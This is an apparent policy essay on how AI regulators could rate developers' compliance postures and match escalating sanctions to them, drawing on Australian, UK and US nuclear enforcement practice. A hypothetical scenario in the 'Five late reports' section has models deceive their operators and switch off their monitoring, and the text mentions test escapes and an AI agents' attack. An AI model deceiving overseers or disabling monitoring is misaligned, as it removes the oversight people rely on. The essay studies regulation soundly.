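In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Zvi Mowshowitz took the October share filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own, and thought the company was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic announced a delay that it had undertaken alone. It seems to have described itself to investors as less cautious than it turned out to be, perhaps because investors like caution less than readers of Amodei's essays do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

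The delay is probably moderate evidence of commitment. If a committed company were twice as likely as an uncommitted one to accept such a delay without an incident, the probability of commitment would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. That ratio is only a guess, but the eight-to-one ratio in the earlier example would be hard to defend here, because part of the delay's benefit was protection from theft and nobody outside the company has confirmed the schedule. The delay is also evidence of the company's attitude to the risk rather than to any authority, since no authority had asked for it.

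### Pledges that bind the insincere

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept all this and reply that sincerity does not matter, because other people may hold a company to a promise it published for show.

Staff give developers one reason to keep their stated safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He reports a similar but less consistent effect with customers and the media. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, because it justifies building the technology he warns about. But skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company that breaks a well-known promise has to explain itself to people who can easily get another job.

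Staff influence is limited. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all developers. They would have had less need to ask if they thought they could hold their own employers to a slower pace.

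Law is the stronger reason, now that California can enforce a large developer's framework against it under SB 53. A year earlier, the watchdog's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex would have been only an accusation of hypocrisy. A developer can still weaken its promises, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

*Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward*, an essay from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, recommends judging the intent of a company's actions separately from their impact. A company that accepts outside testing to improve its image may still raise the standard for the whole industry, and the essay argues that governments should reward the result without worrying about the motive. This is sensible advice for a government deciding what to encourage, but it is less useful to an official who has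 to predict what the company will do when a good image no longer benefits it.

Unfortunately, enforcement also encourages vague pledges. Once a promise can lead to a fine, lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may" and thresholds with goals. A developer that still leaves a precise, demanding promise in its framework accepts a risk that a rival with vaguer promises avoids, so enforceable promises are better evidence of commitment than unenforceable ones. Complying with such a promise is weaker evidence than retaining it, because a capitulating company will also comply.

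The reply therefore shows that pledges are worth having, but not that they reveal a developer's posture. The critic Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he did not think the company's call in June for a way to slow development was genuine. Even if he was right, outsiders can check the promises Anthropic has made since. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, committed the company to bringing in evaluators with employee-like access, and by the end of November it had begun working with them.

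### What reveals most

The table ranks kinds of evidence from most to least revealing. The order depends on how much harder an act would be for an uncommitted company than for a committed one, whether an outsider can check it, and whether it concerns an authority or only the risk. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle rows could reasonably change places.

| Rank | Evidence | Why it reveals that much | Main reason for doubt |
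|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giving an authority damaging information that no law requires | An uncommitted company would have the most to hide, and the act is addressed to the authority | The company may expect the news to leak anyway |
| 2 | Letting independent evaluators see internal records and publish what they find | The company gives up control over what outsiders learn | It may choose friendly evaluators or limit what they see |
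| 3 | Keeping a precise promise after it has become expensive | The company had a reason to break it | The law or a rival's scandal may have left no choice |
| 4 | Accepting a delay or lost sales without an incident | Competitors may gain from it | Outsiders can seldom measure the cost, and the company may benefit in other ways |
| 5 | Rewriting a promise | The timing and direction show which promises had begun to hurt | New knowledge may justify the change |
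| 6 | Publishing a precise promise that the law will enforce | A vaguer promise would have been safer | The company can amend it later |
| 7 | Scoring well on public disclosure | Documents take some effort to produce | Large companies have more staff to write them |
| 8 | Signing a general pledge | Refusing may be revealing | Nearly everyone signs |

The evidence at the top of the table is also the rarest. A developer may go years without an incident it could have hidden, and meanwhile the regulator will mostly see pledges and disclosures. The regulator can get better evidence by asking for something slightly inconvenient that the law doesn't require, such as the log of a near miss, and noting how the developer responds.

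## How a regulator could classify developers

Tax authorities have rated large companies' cooperation for years, and the American nuclear regulator reduces fines for companies that find and fix their own violations. An AI office could borrow from both, though neither has shown that officials can judge attitude accurately.

### The Australian Taxation Office

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) based its Compliance Model partly on Valerie Braithwaite's postures. A task force on the cash economy developed the model between 1996 and 1998, as Braithwaite and Job explain. The model is a pyramid of four attitudes, and the officer on a case judges which one fits the taxpayer. According to the ATO's *How we help and influence taxpayers*, the ATO makes compliance easy for people who are willing to do the right thing and supports those who try but don't always succeed. It tries to detect and deter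 those who don't want to comply, and uses the full force of the law against those who have decided not to.

Game players don't clearly fit any of these attitudes, since they usually insist that they are complying. John Braithwaite suggested an egg-shaped model instead of a pyramid for large businesses, because so many of them operate in the grey areas of tax law. *From responsive regulation to dynamic participation* (2012) argued more generally that the model was too narrow to improve voluntary compliance much further.

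In 2010 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) introduced a separate rating for large businesses, which combined the likelihood that a company would break the rules with the consequences if it did. The main evaluation is the Inspector-General of Taxation's *Review into aspects of the Australian Taxation Office's use of compliance risk* (2013). For the largest companies, the team on the case filled in a template covering the company's effective tax rate, governance, past compliance and "willing participation", such as whether it voluntarily disclosed doubtful transactions. A panel met once a year and settled each rating by a two-thirds vote, senior executives approved it, and the ATO wrote to the company's chief executive. In 2013 the ATO rated 6 companies "higher risk", 86 "key", about 300 medium risk and about 750 lower risk. The first two groups differed mainly in transparency, and the higher-risk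 companies faced the closest scrutiny.

One senior official complained that a minority of companies were "game playing" when they answered information requests. They sent documents marked "draft", left out material they considered irrelevant, or claimed legal privilege without saying why.

The Inspector-General approved of the template and the panel, which kept any one officer from deciding a rating alone. But nobody could reliably tell whether the ratings were accurate, because the ATO did not audit a random sample of companies for comparison.

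The two also disagreed about whether secrecy is evidence of non-compliance. Citing Bayes' theorem, the ATO argued that once open companies had disclosed their tax positions, the uncertainty applied to a smaller group, so each remaining company was more likely to be non-compliant. Suppose 10 of 100 companies have doubtful tax positions, and 60 are open. If 6 of the doubtful companies are open, the other 4 are among the 40 secretive companies, which is still 10 per cent. If only 1 is open, the other 9 are among the secretive companies, which is 22.5 per cent. The ATO's argument therefore works only if secretive companies are more likely to have doubtful tax positions, and the ATO needed random audits to find out whether they were.

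The Inspector-General recommended recording cooperation separately from risk, using factual questions such as whether a company answers informal requests, why not if it doesn't, and whether it has claimed privilege correctly. The ATO agreed but still called transparency "pivotal" to judging risk.

The ATO's current scheme for the 100 largest groups gives attitude a smaller role. According to its *Top 100 income tax assurance program*, officials must be satisfied about more than 90 per cent of a company's tax before they consider seven other factors, including cooperative behaviour. A company can lose the top rating by being uncooperative, but cooperation alone isn't enough to earn it. The share of companies with the top rating rose from 6 per cent in 2019 to 64 per cent in June 2025. The ATO credits settled disputes, better governance and more active engagement. Some companies may also have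 learned which documents earn a good rating.

Under the ATO's *Action Differentiation Framework*, transparent companies get a lighter approach. Secretive companies that repeatedly take risky positions face formal demands for information until they improve.

### The UK's Business Risk Review

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used to sort large businesses into two groups, low risk and everyone else. HMRC's *Large Business compliance*, a consultation paper, describes this rating as key in determining how much scrutiny a business received. In *Moving Beyond Avoidance*, most of the people Freedman, Loomer and Vella interviewed had serious questions about how HMRC's reforms worked in practice, especially the risk rating. *Tax risk and tax avoidance* reports that measuring openness had general support, but that some companies did not think a low-risk rating was worth giving up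 legal ways of reducing their tax.

HMRC replaced the system in October 2019, after commissioning interviews with 40 large businesses (HMRC, *Value of Low Risk status to large businesses qualitative research*, 2022). The new review has four ratings, from low to high risk, and 24 indicators of behaviour (HMRC, *Large Business Survey 2022*). HMRC's staff manual page *TCRM3100* sets out the steps. Specialists rate the company separately for each tax. The manager responsible for the company then decides the overall rating, agrees on what the company should improve and records the company's comments. Low-risk companies usually have a review every three years and the others at least once a year. Officials note a company's size and complexity but do not rate them, so even the largest can be low risk.

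Under HMRC's *TCRM3360*, officials consider whether they had to send repeated reminders, whether they could talk to the staff who knew the answer, and whether the company raised a doubtful issue when it arose or only after filing. A second official must countersign a company's first low-risk rating. Missing information does not by itself count as a failed indicator. The official has to explain why not knowing is a risk and what someone will do about it.

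The ratings still mix attitude with competence. A company can be "moderate-high" because it is sometimes uncooperative or because its accounting systems are weak, and a regulator would want to treat the two cases differently. According to HMRC, a company is also automatically high risk for internal governance if it fails one indicator, on preventing its staff from helping others evade tax.

Large businesses account for 12 per cent of the UK's tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid. The National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026) puts their share at about £3 million per business. Accurate ratings could help HMRC find that money, but the size of the gap does not show whether the ratings are accurate.

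### Credit for finding one's own violations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives companies credit for their conduct but does not rate their general attitude. Its Enforcement Policy sorts violations into four levels of severity. At the lowest level, a plant that records the problem in its corrective action programme and fixes it will usually avoid a formal citation. For more serious violations that could bring a fine, staff consider who found the problem and whether the company corrected it promptly and thoroughly. The company can present its case before staff decide.

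A company with a clean recent record can usually avoid a fine for a less serious violation in this group by correcting it well. If the company has had serious enforcement action in roughly the past two years, or the violation was wilful or especially grave, it normally needs credit for both finding and correcting the problem to avoid a fine. It pays the standard fine if it earns only one credit, and double if it earns neither. Staff can depart from this formula. For operating reactors, the NRC now uses the formula mainly for violations that were wilful, obstructed the regulator or had actual consequences.

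A regulator could apply such a rule to AI incidents like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so it would probably get no credit for finding the problem, though it could still get credit for correcting it. An official could decide both questions without judging OpenAI's attitude.

A good reputation can still mislead a nuclear regulator. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions because it considered the plant's owner a good performer. The case is a strong argument against letting a favourable rating reduce the evidence officials collect, although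 it was not a failure of enforcement credit.

### Indicators for AI developers

An AI office could combine the ATO's panel, HMRC's rule about missing information and the NRC's attention to who found a problem. Officials would first record what a developer did, then which posture best fits that conduct.

| What officials observe | Commitment | Capitulation | Resistance | Disengagement | Game playing |
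|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Early, with causes and near misses | On time, with what the form requires | On time, with objections | Late or missing | On time, using a narrow definition of "incident" |
| Problems nobody else has found | Volunteers them | Reports those the law covers | Reports them while disputing the duty | Does not look | Volunteers only trivial ones |
| Information requests | Answers and adds useful context | Answers exactly what the office asked | Openly refuses part, with reasons | Needs repeated reminders | Sends many documents but few useful ones |
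| Evaluators' access | Offers the models that worry it most | Gives the access required | Disputes the terms and proposes others | Leaves the request unanswered | Steers evaluators toward easy cases |
| Staff who raise concerns | Fixes the problem and tells the office | Follows the required procedure | Lets them speak, then argues its own case | Ignores them | Uses lawyers to keep their concerns confidential |
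| An ambiguous rule | Asks, and follows its purpose meanwhile | Adopts the office's reading | Argues openly for another reading | Takes no interest | Uses the convenient reading, then finds another gap |

The office would need legal powers to see much of this. To judge whether incident reports are complete, it would have to inspect the developer's internal log, including events the developer decided not to report. It would also need powers to demand documents, send evaluators to test models used only inside the company, interview staff in private and issue binding clarifications of ambiguous rules.

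Existing state laws provide only some of these powers. SB 53, for example, does not give California's Office of Emergency Services a general right to inspect incident logs. Without access to the logs, an official could easily mistake a skilled game player for a developer that capitulates.

The office should also separately record the causes of non-compliance, as the ATO does, because confusion about the law can look like defiance. In *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, John Braithwaite (1993) quotes a review of ATO audits of the 100 largest companies. The review attributed non-compliance mainly to unclear law and found only one prosecution for evasion. AI law is newer than tax law, so officials should expect plenty of honest disagreement about what it means.

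### A sample scoring sheet

Larkfield is an invented developer. The sheet covers its dealings with New York's AI office and California's Attorney General from January to June 2027. Each indicator is worth one point, which officials give to the posture that fits best or split between two postures. If they had no chance to observe an indicator, they give no point for it. They name a leading posture only if they have observed at least four indicators and one posture has more than half the points.

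| Indicator | Toward New York's AI office | Points | Toward California's Attorney General | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Filed two complete reports, 70 and 71 hours after the incidents | Capitulation 1 | Owes this office no routine reports | None |
| Problems nobody else has found | None has come to light | None | Disclosed a second escape before investigators knew of it | Commitment 1 |
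| Information requests | Answered on the last permitted day | Capitulation 1 | Gave 40 of 60 records, listed the rest and offered a confidential review | Resistance 1 |
| Evaluators' access | Admitted them to the two models the office named | Capitulation 1 | Refused the state's expert and proposed an independent one | Resistance 1 |
| Staff who raise concerns | Investigated two complaints and fixed one problem | Commitment ½, capitulation ½ | Told engineers to refer investigators to its lawyers | Resistance ½, game playing ½ |
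| An ambiguous rule | Adopted the office's definition of an incident | Capitulation 1 | Asked a court to narrow the subpoena | Resistance 1 |

Larkfield's leading posture toward New York is capitulation (4.5 of 5 points), while its leading posture toward the Attorney General is resistance (3.5 of 5). Averaging its scores across the two would misdescribe both relationships.

The second label could easily change. If investigators discovered that Larkfield's list of withheld records left out the ten most damaging ones, the point for information requests would move to game playing and resistance would fall to 2.5 points. Larkfield would then have no leading posture toward the Attorney General. That is probably the right result, because officials should look again before they decide what the omission means.

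A real sheet would also give the evidence for each entry, the strongest innocent explanation and an expiry date. For example, Larkfield's lawyers may have spoken for the engineers only because lawyers normally do so in litigation. Officials should enter each fact only once. The ATO's own auditors noticed that its template covered "willing participation" in two places, which could give the same evidence too much weight. Giving every entry equal points is crude, since disclosing an escape the regulator didn't know about reveals more about a developer than answering a letter on time, but nobody has the data to set better weights.

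### How often officials would be wrong

Suppose one developer in five is a game player, and a test correctly classifies 80 per cent of game players and 80 per cent of other developers. Among 100 developers, it flags 16 of the 20 game players and 16 of the 80 others, so only half of the 32 flagged developers are game players. It clears the other 68, of whom 4, or about 6 per cent, are game players. The test's result is therefore much more reliable when it clears a developer than when it flags one.

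A second, independent test with the same accuracy would help. It would flag about 13 of the 16 game players again and about 3 of the 16 others, so roughly 80 per cent of the developers flagged twice would be game players. A second official reading the same letters would not count as an independent test.

There are only a handful of frontier developers. If there were five, a test that is 80 per cent accurate would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of classifying them all correctly. The office also could not learn much about the test's accuracy from so few developers. If the test classified four of the five correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent.

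Officials would learn more by checking events than by counting companies. The Inspector-General proposed auditing taxpayers at random and reimbursing the extra costs of those found compliant. An AI office could instead take a random sample of the events each developer decided not to report and have an engineer check those decisions. It could also record how it expects each developer to respond to its next request, then count how often its predictions were right.

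Raters will disagree too. In Wang and colleagues' study, two researchers agreed on about 76 per cent of yes-or-no questions about public documents, and judging an attitude is harder. High agreement can also be misleading, because two officials who each flagged one developer in five at random would still agree 68 per cent of the time, mostly about developers that neither had flagged. Two officials should therefore score each developer separately before the panel meets, and the panel should record how far apart their scores were.

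### Gamed indicators and captured raters

Companies will study any indicator that affects how a regulator treats them. Australian tax advisers pointed out that a company could ask the ATO for many rulings on easy questions to appear open. An AI developer could similarly report dozens of harmless near misses. The office could publish its indicators so that developers know what it expects, but keep secret which events it will sample. It should also look at what a developer discloses rather than how often it does so.

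An official who deals with the same developer every week may come to share its point of view, or may hope to work there. *From Principles to Rules* assumes that AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which would make them depend on developers for both. New York's office will also depend on large developers for its running costs. The case officer should therefore supply the evidence but have no vote on the panel, and at least one panel member should come from outside the office. Rotating case officers would also help, though a small office may have nobody else who understands the models.

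### Labels that provoke defiance

A company that learns its regulator considers it a game player may decide that cooperation is pointless. In the nursing home research, homes deteriorated after visits from inspectors with a stigmatising attitude, which gives some reason for concern. The Inspector-General thought the ATO's description of tax positions as "controversial" could be pejorative and recommended "contestable" instead. Even a favourable label can cause problems. The ATO dropped a plan to tell smaller businesses they were low risk after tax advisers warned that many would contact them to discuss the letter, adding to their costs.

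The ATO's *How we assess risk* says that its perception of risk "does not assert non-compliance". This may not reassure a chief executive much if the rating still brings closer scrutiny. If a listed developer's label leaked, it could also affect the share price and give the company a reason to sue.

Keeping the rating secret would avoid some of these problems, but the developer could not correct mistakes in it. A better approach is to show the developer the full sheet in private, let it reply before the panel votes, and describe its conduct without derogatory labels. The company can respond to a specific statement such as "You have twice left test escapes out of your reports." HMRC's *TCRM3320* similarly requires officials to explain a rating in plain language the company can follow.

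### Rating conduct alone

An AI office could also copy the NRC's rules for setting fines and leave posture out. It would record who found each problem, how quickly the developer reported it and whether the correction worked. Raters would agree more often, courts could review the result more easily, and developers would have less reason to feel insulted. Until the late 1990s, the NRC graded plants' overall performance, and critics complained that the grades were subjective. In 2000 it adopted a system that relies more on measured indicators and the safety significance of inspection findings.

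Conduct alone should be enough to decide whether a developer broke the law and to set the starting point of a fine. It is less helpful when two developers have the same record, but one misunderstood the definition of an incident and the other searched it for an exemption. An official who has also seen how each developer answers letters and treats evaluators might predict which one will accept a clarification.

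Posture is useful mainly for that prediction, and a longer record of conduct might work just as well. The office could test this by having one official forecast each developer's next response from its compliance record alone, while another uses both the record and the posture sheet. If the second official's forecasts are no better after a year or two, the office should drop the postures and keep the record.

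## Matching escalation to posture

Knowing a developer's posture is useful only if it would change how the regulator treats some developers, and Valerie Braithwaite thinks it should. Every developer starts near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, but its posture affects how the regulator first approaches it, how quickly sanctions increase and which sanction is worth threatening.

### Responses to each posture

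A regulator dealing with a committed developer mainly has to avoid spoiling a good relationship. Braithwaite and colleagues recommend recognising what such firms do well and building on it, but they would keep material rewards out of the enforcement pyramid. If New York's AI office cut the annual charge for any developer that stopped reporting late, a developer could report late at first to qualify for the cut.

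Extra rules only give a capitulating developer more requirements to meet without commitment to their purpose. Braithwaite and colleagues describe experienced inspectors who talk to capitulating managers as though they were committed, even when the inspectors know they aren't, because this makes commitment seem normal and expected. They also advise regulators to find the people who already care about the goal and strengthen their position inside the firm. An AI office could ask the head of safety, rather than the lawyers, to present the company's plan for preventing another incident. Capitulation can also be useful, since a firm willing to settle can end a dispute quickly.

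Resisters need a fair hearing, but a hearing helps only if the official is prepared to act on a good objection. A meeting where nobody has the authority to change anything will not win over a developer that objects to the 72-hour reporting deadline.

A fair hearing is less likely to change the attitude of disengaged firms and game players. Braithwaite and colleagues argue that both groups respond to an "aura of power", which a regulator has when it is clearly serious and able to act. A moderate threat may increase their defiance more than their fear, and only a very large one makes them give up. If that is right, a long series of slowly rising fines is the worst way to treat a disengaged developer. The regulator should warn it early that it could lose the right to offer a model, and carry out the threat if necessary. Braithwaite and colleagues also favour laws based on broad principles as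 a remedy for ritualism. Such laws should also help against game players, who exploit detailed rules.

### Today's breach and tomorrow's consent

A sanction can correct a breach and still leave the regulator worse off. In her chapter in the volume edited by Drahos, Valerie Braithwaite asks regulators to be clear about whether they want to punish a firm or to secure improvement and future cooperation. After a breach, she wants them to return to the firm to rebuild its commitment as well as check that it now complies.

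Her example of lost consent is Australian student debt. In 1989 the government replaced free university education with loans, which graduates repaid through the tax system once they earned enough. Eliza Ahmed found that people who thought the loans unjust and were dissatisfied with their education responded by abusing work expense claims and leaving income off their tax returns. Collecting the loans through the tax system was efficient, but it made some people less willing to pay tax.

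An AI regulator runs a similar risk because it needs to know much more than the law requires developers to report. Suppose a regulator fines a developer for a late report and humiliates it in a press release. The next report may well arrive on time, but the engineers who used to call voluntarily about near misses may stop calling. The regulator could instead have imposed the same fine, explained how it reached the figure and told the developer what would end the extra scrutiny.

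### Existing powers arranged as a pyramid

Nobody designed the powers over AI developers as a single pyramid. The table arranges the main ones roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Step | Power | Amount or effect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The European Commission can open a structured dialogue about a model's risks | The Commission can make a developer's promises binding | Since 2 August 2026 |
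| Demand for information | Subpoenas from California's Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The company must produce records or contest the demand | September and October 2026 |
| Audit | Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year | From 2028 |
| Fine | California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Fine | New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
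| Fine | The EU's AI Act | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Court order | Lawsuits by state attorneys general or the FTC | Changes to how the company operates | California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 |
| Loss of a model | The EU's AI Act | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Since 2 August 2026 |
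| Loss of a model | US export controls | Foreign users lose access | Used in June 2026 |

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and has no AI safety statute to enforce. Curi (2026) first reported the agency's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency had begun its investigation in the summer and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October, the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). That timing may make the demand feel like a sanction, though it isn't one. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a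 first deception. It obtains an order instead, and each violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000.

American states have few options between a small fine and a lawsuit that can take years. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion over nine months, so the highest SB 53 fine for one violation equals about 12 minutes of its revenue. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state office suspend a model on its own authority, impose a fine that grows each day or place an outside monitor in a company. The European Commission has a more complete range of steps. It can accept binding commitments from a company before imposing a fine, and the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion.

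Sanctions can also be too severe to be credible. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) gives the example of revoking a major utility's licence, which a regulator can hardly threaten because everyone knows it won't follow through. A threat to close a developer whose models run in hospitals and government offices would be similarly hard to believe. A threat to suspend one model for a few weeks is much more credible.

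### The model restrictions of summer 2026

The federal government went almost straight to the top of the pyramid in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic then disabled the models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

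The department eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to some American companies. OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, had a limited release the same day (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). By 1 July the department had cleared both Anthropic models to return (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). The episode lasted less than three weeks.

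Capability explains these restrictions better than posture does. The reported reason was that people could get past the safeguards, and a hacker who could do so would be just as dangerous however cooperative Anthropic had been. The main rival explanation is bad relations between Anthropic and the government. Nextgov reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 during a supply chain dispute with Anthropic, and the order may have been partly a continuation of that dispute. But the government also restricted or delayed GPT-5.6, and OpenAI was not part of the dispute.

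The episode shows that a regulator can impose a severe measure without blaming the company and lift it quickly. Such a measure would fit better into a pyramid if developers knew in advance what would trigger a block and end it.

### Five late reports

In March 2027, five hypothetical developers each discover that one of their models has deceived its operators and switched off its monitoring during ordinary work. No one is hurt, but each incident clearly meets New York's legal definition of a reportable incident and must be reported within 72 hours. Each developer reports on the tenth day. In this scenario, the state's AI office has by then gained the power to issue binding rulings and to suspend a model.

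All five must hand over the logs, pay $300,000 for reporting a week late, and keep the model offline until an outside engineer confirms that the monitoring works. Posture affects what the office does beyond this minimum.

| Posture | Explanation for the delay | First response | Next step if that fails | Condition for stepping down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Its engineers wanted to find the cause first | A call between engineers, and an invitation to help write guidance on early reports | A written promise with dates | It sends its next report on time, even if incomplete |
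| Capitulation | It was waiting for the official form | A clear deadline, and a request for its own plan to catch such failures sooner | A binding promise, with a daily fine for breaking it | It carries out the plan between inspections |
| Resistance | Nobody can describe an incident properly in 72 hours | A hearing within two weeks before an official new to the case, then a decision with reasons | A court order | It follows the decision, even while appealing |
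| Disengagement | None, and it has ignored three letters | A notice to the chief executive giving the date on which the office will suspend a second model | Suspension | A named executive takes charge and answers every request for six months |
| Game playing | The clock started on day eight, when its lawyers confirmed the incident | A binding ruling that the clock starts when any employee suspects an incident, and a check of the log for similar cases | A fine for each misclassified event, then an outside monitor | It applies the ruling to a doubtful case before anyone asks |

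The resister's hearing might end in a compromise, with a short notice due in 72 hours and a full account due in 30 days. The office would then have to give the other four developers the same terms. The committed developer would probably welcome them, since it missed the deadline because it was trying to write a complete report.

The office can also use the first responses to check its judgement, which will sometimes be wrong. If the developer is silent because it has lost its only compliance officer, the notice to the chief executive should bring an apologetic call the same day, and the office can offer help instead of preparing a suspension.

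Stepping down can be harder than escalating. Baldwin and Black note that punishment may damage the relationship that gentler methods depend on, and that a constant threat of punishment can make voluntary compliance impossible. The last column therefore lists conditions that the developer can meet without the office's goodwill and that the office can check.

### Whether developers will respond as predicted

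The case for tailoring escalation to posture depends on regulators being able to recognise developers' postures. It also requires that developers with different postures react differently to the same treatment, that treating them unequally is fair and lawful, and that everyone survives the first failure.

Tit-for-tat enforcement responds in kind to a firm's conduct. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, stresses that it includes forgiveness, because inspectors return to gentler methods once a reluctant firm begins to comply. Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used evolutionary game theory to work out when tit-for-tat produces cooperation. One condition is that firms care enough about future encounters with the regulator to give up the short-term gains from evasion.

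Suppose that concealing an incident saves a developer $30 million now. The regulator finds out and responds with extra inspections that cost the developer $5 million a quarter, starting next quarter. If the developer counts each quarter's costs at 90 per cent of the previous quarter's, permanent inspections cost it

5 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $45 million,

so it does better to report. If it counts them at 80 per cent, they cost it only $20 million and concealment pays. Forgiveness also reduces the cost. Inspections that end after a year cost about $15.5 million at the 90 per cent rate, so the regulator would have to make them about twice as expensive to deter concealment.

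AI developers may give the future even less weight. A company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to worry about how a state office will treat it in 2029.

Gezelius adds a moral condition to tit-for-tat, which he expects to work best where people support what the law requires, accept the legislator's authority and agree with the law about who is blameworthy. Several developers have disputed whether individual states should regulate them. They may also disagree with the law about blame. An engineer who regards an escape that harmed nobody as an ordinary bug will probably think a fine for reporting it late is arbitrary. Gezelius bases his hypothesis about tit-for-tat on earlier research and does not test it on AI companies.

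There is little direct evidence on tit-for-tat. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how businesses perceived a regulator's actions during investigations and found little tit-for-tat in practice. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it improved behaviour and none that it improved attitudes. A restorative approach, which concentrates on repairing harm and relationships, had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. Escalation may therefore help correct a current breach, while restorative methods may make businesses more willing to accept regulation in future, in which case a regulator needs both.

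Parker and Nielsen also found that firms which saw the Australian competition regulator as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. Only a minority of firms saw the regulator as responsive. Neither finding shows that officials do better by sorting firms into five postures, and the pyramid's popularity doesn't show this either. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) suggests that the pyramid appeals to practitioners partly because it endorses their professional autonomy, even though gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice.

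Tit-for-tat is even harder when regulators' authority overlaps. Baldwin and Black, who studied enforcement by a British environment department, found that several regulators often shared responsibility for the same problem, and warned that firms may not know which one to listen to. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026 (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026), one day after California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI. If OpenAI had cooperated fully with one authority that week, it would still have faced the other's demands, and might have concluded that cooperation made no difference.

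### The compliance trap

A regulator can also lose the political support it needs to escalate. *The “Compliance” Trap* (Parker, 2006) describes how this can happen, drawing on Australian cartel enforcement. Fines alone often fail to persuade firms that they did wrong, so the regulator adds moral criticism. If politicians do not regard the offence as serious, firms see the criticism as unfair or stigmatising, which makes them less likely to comply in the long run. Large firms may then lobby to weaken the regulator, and most regulators avoid this conflict by enforcing the law softly.

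AI regulators could easily fall into this trap. Developers' executives and investors have already paid for campaigns against a legislator who wrote a safety law, and Congress may take away the states' powers altogether. An office could reduce the danger by first pursuing conduct that most people would regard as wrong, such as deliberately hiding an incident, rather than a missing page in a transparency report.

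Tailoring could make the trap worse by giving frightened regulators an excuse to delay. A regulator that doesn't want to fight a powerful developer can call it a resister, schedule another hearing and describe the delay as responsive regulation. Deadlines for each hearing and a minimum penalty that officials cannot waive would make such delays harder.

### Equal breaches and unequal treatment

The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that responsive regulation values effective compliance above proportionality and consistency. As Baldwin and Black summarise her argument, a regulator may treat a cooperative firm leniently after it causes widespread harm and punish an uncooperative one harshly for something minor.

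A regulator can partly answer this objection, as the example of the five late reporters shows. All five pay the same fine for reporting late. The disengaged developer faces suspension because it has also ignored three letters, and the game player faces further fines only if it misclassifies more events. Courts already treat people differently for what they do after an offence, such as destroying evidence or helping investigators. The objection is much stronger when a regulator punishes an attitude that has not yet led to any further breach.

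Written guidelines would make the office's decisions more consistent, but Baldwin and Black warn that such guidelines can also overload officials with procedure and settle important policies without much democratic scrutiny. The statutes also limit how far penalties can depend on posture. SB 53 ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation, so a California court might reject a larger fine for a bad attitude. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider an infringement's gravity and duration, but also any commitments the developer has made, which gives the Commission more room to consider posture.

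American regulators face a stricter limit when a developer's opposition consists of speech. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. The same department will receive New York's incident reports. Under this ruling, it almost certainly could not offer a developer a lighter response in exchange for ending its funding of campaigns against the RAISE Act.

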